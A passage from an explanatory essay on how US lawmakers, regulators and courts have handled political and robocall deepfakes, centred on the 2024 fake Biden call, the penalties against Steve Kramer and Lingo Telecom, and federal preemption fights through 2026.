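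The Senate Rules Committee approved the bill in May 2024, but it expired at the end of that Congress. Klobuchar and Hawley reintroduced it in 2025, and it had not become law by the 2026 midterms.

### The Federal Election Commission's answer

Reality Defender had hoped for faster action from the Federal Election Commission, and in a 2023 letter it objected even to the 60 days allowed for public comment. It wanted the agency to back up the scanning of political material with fines and the removal of content. It was most concerned about deception by the campaigns themselves, which it considered a more direct threat than disinformation from ordinary users.

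After 13 months, the Federal Election Commission declined in September 2024 to write a new rule on AI. Instead, it issued an interpretation confirming that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

That ban is narrow. It covers candidates and their agents who falsely present themselves as acting for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent, and people who pose as a campaign to raise money. It does not clearly cover a candidate who puts out a fake video of an opponent but openly signs the advertisement, since viewers are deceived about what the opponent said but not about who paid for it. This is probably the most tempting use of a deepfake for a campaign.

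### The free-speech cases in California and Minnesota

Political speech has the strongest protection under the First Amendment, and American courts do not allow governments to ban a statement merely because it is false. California soon encountered these limits. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a fake campaign advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes that September, and Kohls sued.

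One of the laws, AB 2839, restricted the distribution of deceptive election content and required parodies to carry a prominent label. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of it, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He struck the law down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment.

The companion law, AB 2655, was much closer to Colman's platform duty because it required large platforms to remove some deceptive election content and label other material. X joined the challenge, and Mendez struck this law down in the same month, but on different grounds, ruling that it conflicted with Section 230.

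Section 230 is a federal law, so it overrides state laws that impose liability inconsistent with it. Congress can amend Section 230, as it did in 2018 when it created an exception for sex trafficking. A federal version of AB 2655 could therefore survive the objection that defeated California's, as long as it included a clear exception to Section 230.

Congress cannot legislate its way around the First Amendment, however, so the ruling on AB 2839 is the more serious warning for federal lawmakers.

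Minnesota's law has fared better so far, largely because its challengers had procedural problems. In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino denied a request by Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, to block it. She found that Kohls lacked standing because his labelled parodies fell outside the law, and that Franson had waited too long to claim an emergency. The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. X filed a separate challenge in April 2025, relying on the First Amendment and Section 230.

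Klobuchar anticipated the satire objection at the hearing. She said that drafting her bill "wasn't easy", and that Democratic and Republican lawyers had worked out how to allow for satire within the Constitution. Her bill is better protected against that objection than California's law in at least one respect, because it exempts parody without requiring a label that could ruin the joke. Minnesota's statute has no express exemption for satire, so it is an awkward model for Congress.

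Even with the exemption, somebody has to decide whether a video is a joke, and a campaign can call almost any attack a parody after the fact. A judge might also ask why candidates cannot simply respond with the truth. Colman answers that corrections arrive late and reach fewer people. This is a good reason to worry about a fake released the night before an election, but a weaker reason to ban one released months earlier.

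### Political deepfakes and their effect on votes

The transcript of the 2024 Senate Judiciary Committee hearing shows that political deepfakes were already circulating. Klobuchar described a video in which Senator Elizabeth Warren appeared to say that Republicans shouldn't vote. Gupta mentioned fakes of Hillary Clinton endorsing Governor Ron DeSantis and of Donald Trump with Black voters. He thought some fakes were meant to make the politician shown seem more relatable, rather than to attack them.

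Political campaigns that make deepfakes are easier to regulate than anonymous trolls and foreign governments because they are usually easy to identify and contact.

But campaigns can also use AI for harmless material such as background footage, which the Klobuchar-Hawley bill would mostly allow. A detector that scanned every political advertisement, as Reality Defender proposed, would flag both a generated sunset and a fabricated speech. A disclosure rule could cover both, but a ban would have to be written to apply only to the speech.

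None of the examples from the hearing shows that a deepfake changed anyone's vote. To find that out, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see a deepfake, and even then an effect on opinions might fade before election day. The effect is easy to overestimate, as Colman's own record shows. In his written testimony of April 2024, he warned that without urgent legislation deepfakes would have "a sizable impact on our election this November". Congress passed no such law, but less than 45 days before the election, Colman wrote in *U.S. Agencies Warn Against Deepfake Influence as Election Nears* that no major AI-fueled incident had yet greatly disrupted American democracy. He also relayed a US agency's warning that Russia, China and Iran were using AI to speed up their disinformation.

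He had also acknowledged in that testimony that deepfake campaigns in Taiwan and Slovenia may not have changed the results. New Hampshire had record turnout in its primary after the fake Biden call, although nobody knows what turnout would have been without it. Showing that deepfakes decide elections would take much better evidence, but penalties can be justified without it, because a candidate has a grievance when someone fakes their voice, even if every voter recognizes the fake.

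## AI robocalls, state laws and the pace of US action

Colman's broadest complaint is that American authorities act on deepfakes only after someone has been hurt. The fake Biden call is a good test of that claim because investigators later documented the call almost minute by minute.

### The fake Biden call

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and emailed it to a New Orleans magician at 8:57 am on Saturday 20 January 2024. The magician, who received $150, used voice-cloning software from ElevenLabs to imitate President Biden's voice, and by 10:13 Kramer had two recordings. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, gave these times in the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) that fined Kramer.

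Kramer made the calls appear to come from the mobile number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Sullivan was leading a campaign to get voters to write in Biden's name because he was not on the primary ballot. The calls went out on the evening of Sunday 21 January, two days before the vote, and urged Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that people who voted in January could not vote in November. Confused strangers began ringing Sullivan while she was at dinner.

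The state attorney general's office estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. The FCC counted 9,581, the last at 7:12 p.m., less than an hour after the start time Kramer had requested. Kramer said he spent $500 in total, or about five cents a call by the FCC's count.

### The 18-day gap

On 8 February the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices fall under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), a 1991 law that restricts calls using "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In a post later that month, Reality Defender complained that this had taken 18 days. The post is unsigned, but it refers to "myself and the Reality Defender team", so Colman probably wrote it. The writer said the US was acting on deepfakes reactively and "at a snail's pace", and added that journalists, not law enforcement, had identified Kramer. He wanted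 the law to require action from phone companies and to anticipate future abuses.

Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC at the time, remembered the same weeks differently, saying, "We acted fast." The FCC did move quickly for a federal agency.

The 18-day count also wrongly assumes that such calls were legal until the FCC ruled. The agency was interpreting the TCPA, which was already 32 years old. Kramer's message was a recording, so the law's language on prerecorded voices applied however he had made it. The FCC imposed his $6 million fine under a separate law, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which bans falsifying caller ID to defraud or cause harm. He could have faced the same charge if he had hired a human impressionist. To set the fine, the FCC started from $1,000 a call, doubled that because the conduct was egregious, and multiplied by the 3,000 calls its staff had checked.

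The point about journalists looks doubtful too. The FCC's footnotes cite a subpoena response dated 7 February from Life Corp., a company that helped transmit the calls, as the evidence that Kramer was the client. Investigators had not announced his name when NBC News published the magician's account, but they seem to have had it for about two weeks by then.

A stronger argument than the one Colman made is that the calls were over within an hour, too soon for any regulator to have ruled. Officials warned voters before the polls opened, but Scanlan, the New Hampshire secretary of state, told the senators that reporters were already in the state looking for a story. Blumenthal pointed out that a fake in a city council race would probably get no such attention. Stopping a call like this one requires action before the phone rings or while the voter is listening, which is why Colman wants duties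 on phone companies.

### What the phone companies could have done

Under STIR/SHAKEN, the phone company that put a call onto the network already had to attach a signed rating of how sure it was that the caller was entitled to use the number shown. Lingo Telecom gave Kramer's calls the top rating without verifying any link between the caller and Sullivan's number, according to FCC findings quoted in the *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire.

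WBUR (2024) reported that the FCC first sought $2 million from Lingo. The company settled for $1 million in August 2024 and agreed to check its customers and their numbers more carefully.

The case supports Colman's call for duties on phone companies more strongly than it supports the kind of detection he sells. A routine check of the number would have exposed the problem without any analysis of the voice. A low rating does not automatically block a call, however, so Lingo would also have had to refuse the calls. Voice detection would matter more when a caller uses their own number.

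The FCC has continued to focus on phone carriers. In April 2026, it announced plans for stricter rules on how well carriers must know the firms that pass them traffic. That July, the FCC (2026) proposed tighter requirements for the database in which carriers describe their efforts against robocalls. These proposals target careless carriers and would apply whether or not a call used a cloned voice.

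### The cases against Kramer

At the 2024 hearing, Whitehouse asked where the gaps in criminal law were. Scanlan replied that it would probably take New Hampshire's own prosecution to find out.

The jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts in June 2025. He had admitted arranging the calls but testified that he meant them as a warning about AI. Ramer reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that his defence argued the voter suppression law did not apply, because the national party had not sanctioned the primary, making it a meaningless straw poll. The defence also said he had not impersonated a candidate, since the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary. If these arguments persuaded the jury, the gaps were in the state's definitions of an election and a candidate, and a law about AI would not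 necessarily have closed them.

Three voters and the League of Women Voters also sued. Kramer never appeared in court, so the judge entered a default judgment against him in November 2025, on a lower standard of proof than the criminal trial required. Each voter won $7,500. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) attributes only $500 of each voter's base award to the TCPA and $2,000 to two state laws on political calls. The court then tripled the total because Kramer had acted knowingly. All three voters had recognised the call as a fake and voted anyway.

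| Action | Main legal basis | Result | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC against Lingo | Caller ID authentication rules | $1 million settlement, August 2024 | Lingo agreed to pay |
| FCC against Kramer | Truth in Caller ID Act | $6 million fine, September 2024 | Kramer refused |
| State prosecution | Voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Acquittal, June 2025 | None due |
| Voters' lawsuit | Voting Rights Act, TCPA and two state laws | $22,500 and a nationwide injunction, November 2025 | Kramer refused |

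Kramer told reporters he would pay neither the fine nor the damages, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and there is no public sign that anyone has since collected the money. The FCC cannot collect an unpaid fine itself and has to refer it to the Justice Department, which can sue. The Supreme Court upheld this system in June 2026 in a case brought by AT&T and Verizon. A company gets a jury trial only if the department sues to enforce the fine, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *SCOTUS Sides With FCC Over Carrier Fines* (2026). Kramer, who was acquitted at his last jury trial, could presumably ask for a jury too if the department sued him.

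### The FCC's unfinished rules

Rosenworcel's FCC also proposed two sets of rules in 2024. One would have made radio and television stations ask whether a political advertisement contained AI-generated content and, if so, broadcast a disclosure. It passed its first vote 3–2 on party lines, according to Pillsbury. Federal Election Commission chairman Sean Cooksey warned that parts of the proposal fell within his agency's exclusive jurisdiction, ABC News' *FCC pursues new rules for AI in political ads* reported. Brendan Carr, then a Republican FCC commissioner, dissented. He said Congress should decide whether to regulate political speech, according to Communications Daily (2024).

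The other proposal, which the FCC (2024) published that September, would define AI-generated calls and add protections. Rosenworcel said it would make callers disclose an AI voice at the start of the call. RCR Wireless reported that Carr voted for this one.

Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule, so Colman's complaint about speed fits them much better than it fits the February 2024 ruling. Carr took over as chairman in January 2025, and that October the agency proposed to simplify or drop several existing TCPA rules, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*.

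### Live calls in a familiar voice

Colman told the senators that the Biden call, one recording sent to everyone, was fairly crude compared with the live impersonations of a spouse or boss that he expected next. The FCC's ruling matters especially for live calls, which contain no recording, so the TCPA applies to them only if the voice counts as "artificial".

The FCC's 2024 ruling has since lost some of its force. Many lower courts had treated the agency's readings of the TCPA as binding. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about unwanted faxes, that district judges in civil suits must interpret the Act independently while giving the agency's view respect. The 2024 ruling still stands, but a defendant can now ask the judge to disagree with it.

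If an AI system does the talking, the defendant would probably lose, because the voice is clearly artificial. A person who speaks live through voice-changing software has a better argument, because they choose and say every word themselves. The FCC would presumably call that voice artificial too, but a judge might disagree.

The rules have other gaps. The TCPA covers artificial voices on home lines and mobile phones, but generally not on ordinary office landlines, where an election official might well take a call about a moved polling place. The FCC also lets political campaigns make prerecorded calls to home landlines without consent. The companies that transmitted Kramer's calls tried to use this exemption. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire did not decide whether it applied, because even exempt calls must give people a working way to opt out, and Kramer's calls instead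 gave Sullivan's phone number.

The damages are also designed for bulk calling. At $500 a call, 9,581 calls could in theory cost a caller about $4.8 million, or three times that if the violation was wilful. A single call made to deceive one person would cost $500, or at most $1,500, which will not deter someone trying to steal a family's savings. Federal wire fraud law carries prison terms and covers such a theft whatever voice the thief uses, but the police still have to find the caller. A caller who impersonates a boss to keep an employee from voting is not after money, so prosecutors would need to rely on voting laws instead.

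### Banks and everyone else

Colman told Klobuchar that banks already scan "every single phone call" they receive, but nobody protects people like his parents and grandparents, who "just don't stand a chance". With email, he said, the provider blocks viruses so that users don't have to recognise them.

The contrast is fair. Software may catch a criminal who rings a bank using a customer's cloned voice, but the customer's mother would have to judge the same kind of call for herself. Ahmed's company offers a free public detector, but it checks files and links, so it is little help during a frightening call.

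But extending the banks' protection to everyone is harder than Colman made it sound. A bank is a party to the calls it scans, whereas a phone company that analysed its customers' conversations would be listening to other people's calls, which federal wiretap law restricts. A detector on the recipient's own phone would avoid much of this problem. In its proposal, the FCC (2024) asked for information on technology that could alert people to AI-generated calls, so it was at least considering the idea. Any such detector would also make mistakes, and it could do serious harm if it warned a parent that a call from a daughter in trouble was probably fake when it was real.

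Colman also suggested borrowing from companies that train staff to spot phishing by sending them fake emails and telling them afterwards. He thought something similar could work "on a very large level". It might, but a government that sent voters deceptive calls to educate them would be doing roughly what Kramer says he was doing.

### Whether other countries moved first

When Hawley asked about AI-generated abuse imagery, Colman answered that the United States led in building the technology but not in regulating it. He said Taiwan, Singapore and "even China" had more advanced rules.

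Colman was right about two of the three. China's rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated and AI-altered media, took effect in January 2023 and require labels. Taiwan changed its election laws in 2023 to let candidates have platforms remove deepfakes of them. Singapore had broad powers over online falsehoods, but its parliament did not pass its ban on deepfakes of election candidates until October 2024, six months after Colman testified. Texas had made some election deepfakes a crime in 2019, so it would be more accurate to say that Congress, rather than the whole country, was behind.

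Gupta, the rival detection executive on the panel, was uneasy about the comparison. Drawing on a book by the Columbia law professor Anu Bradford, he said that the state drives China's approach, rights drive Europe's and the market drives America's. He warned that the Chinese approach seriously harms the public. China's deep synthesis rules show why, since they also ban content that the state prohibits and make companies verify users' real identities, which a government can use to trace dissidents as well as fraudsters. Gupta preferred to make companies bear the costs that deepfakes impose on other people and leave the rest to the market.

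China can also legislate quickly because its government does not have to persuade an opposition or satisfy independent courts. California's experience with its 2024 election laws suggests that an American law passed quickly may not last.

### Writing law for uses that do not exist yet

Colman told the senators that legislation must move faster than AI and anticipate how people will use it. Legislators are not good at predicting technology, and a law broad enough to cover every future abuse will usually restrict a lot of harmless behaviour too.

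Congress wrote the TCPA in 1991 without neural networks in mind, but the Act's phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" describes a cloned voice quite well. The Act also restricts automatic dialling equipment, which it defines as devices that use a random or sequential number generator, as machines did at the time. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court read that definition literally, and most modern dialling software now falls outside it. The plain description of what the recipient hears has remained much more useful than the technical definition. A deepfake law that describes the deception and the harm therefore has a better chance of lasting than one that lists types of AI model.

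However, general wording leaves more open to interpretation. The FCC's interpretation has been less decisive since *McLaughlin*, so companies and victims may wait years for the courts to agree on what the wording means.

### The moratorium and preemption

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to their budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI. Colman objected that comprehensive preemption would leave "potential security gaps" while deepfake attacks were rising. He wrote that states had already waited a long time for Congress to act, and credited them with doing a "tremendous job raising awareness".

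He acknowledged the argument for the moratorium, part of which he had made himself when he complained to the senators about a patchwork of state rules. A video posted in Ohio is visible in Texas, and a company that has to label it differently for each state will spend money on lawyers without making anyone safer. The burden would be greatest for small companies. But this is an argument for replacing state laws with a federal one, and the moratorium included no federal rule on deepfakes.

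The TCPA again suggests a compromise, since it sets national rules but lets states impose stricter ones on artificial and prerecorded calls within their borders. The New Hampshire voters benefited from this kind of arrangement, because most of their damages came from state law. Those state laws do not mention AI, so the moratorium might well have left them in force. Laws specifically about deepfakes would have been more likely to be blocked.

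The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium. In December 2025 President Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. Attorneys general from 36 states had recently written to Congress to oppose preemption, according to Insurance Journal.

The day after the order, Carr said the FCC would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). This is somewhat at odds with his 2024 view that the FCC should leave AI in political advertising to Congress, although a standard for AI models would not regulate political speech as directly.

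An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so opponents of state AI laws still need a court to strike them down or a valid federal law or regulation to displace them. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a general preemption law. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, and any preemption bill still pending then will have to be reintroduced.

### What lawmakers have done since 2024

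Since Colman testified, Congress has enacted one major law on deepfakes, the Take It Down Act. Senators introduced it in June 2024 and the president signed it 11 months later, which is quick for Congress. But sexual deepfakes had been spreading online since late 2017, so in this case Colman was right that Congress waits for harm before it acts. As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted the bills on lawsuits by victims, digital replicas and election deepfakes.

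The states have moved much faster. Klobuchar told the hearing that 11 states had laws on election deepfakes, and by the end of 2025 more than two dozen did. Colman's criticism of slow action therefore applies most strongly to Congress, which helps explain why he opposes the moratorium.

Colman's criticism is weakest on robocalls, the subject on which he first made it. Kramer broke laws that had been in force for years, and the authorities traced him within weeks, but almost three years later he does not appear to have paid anything.
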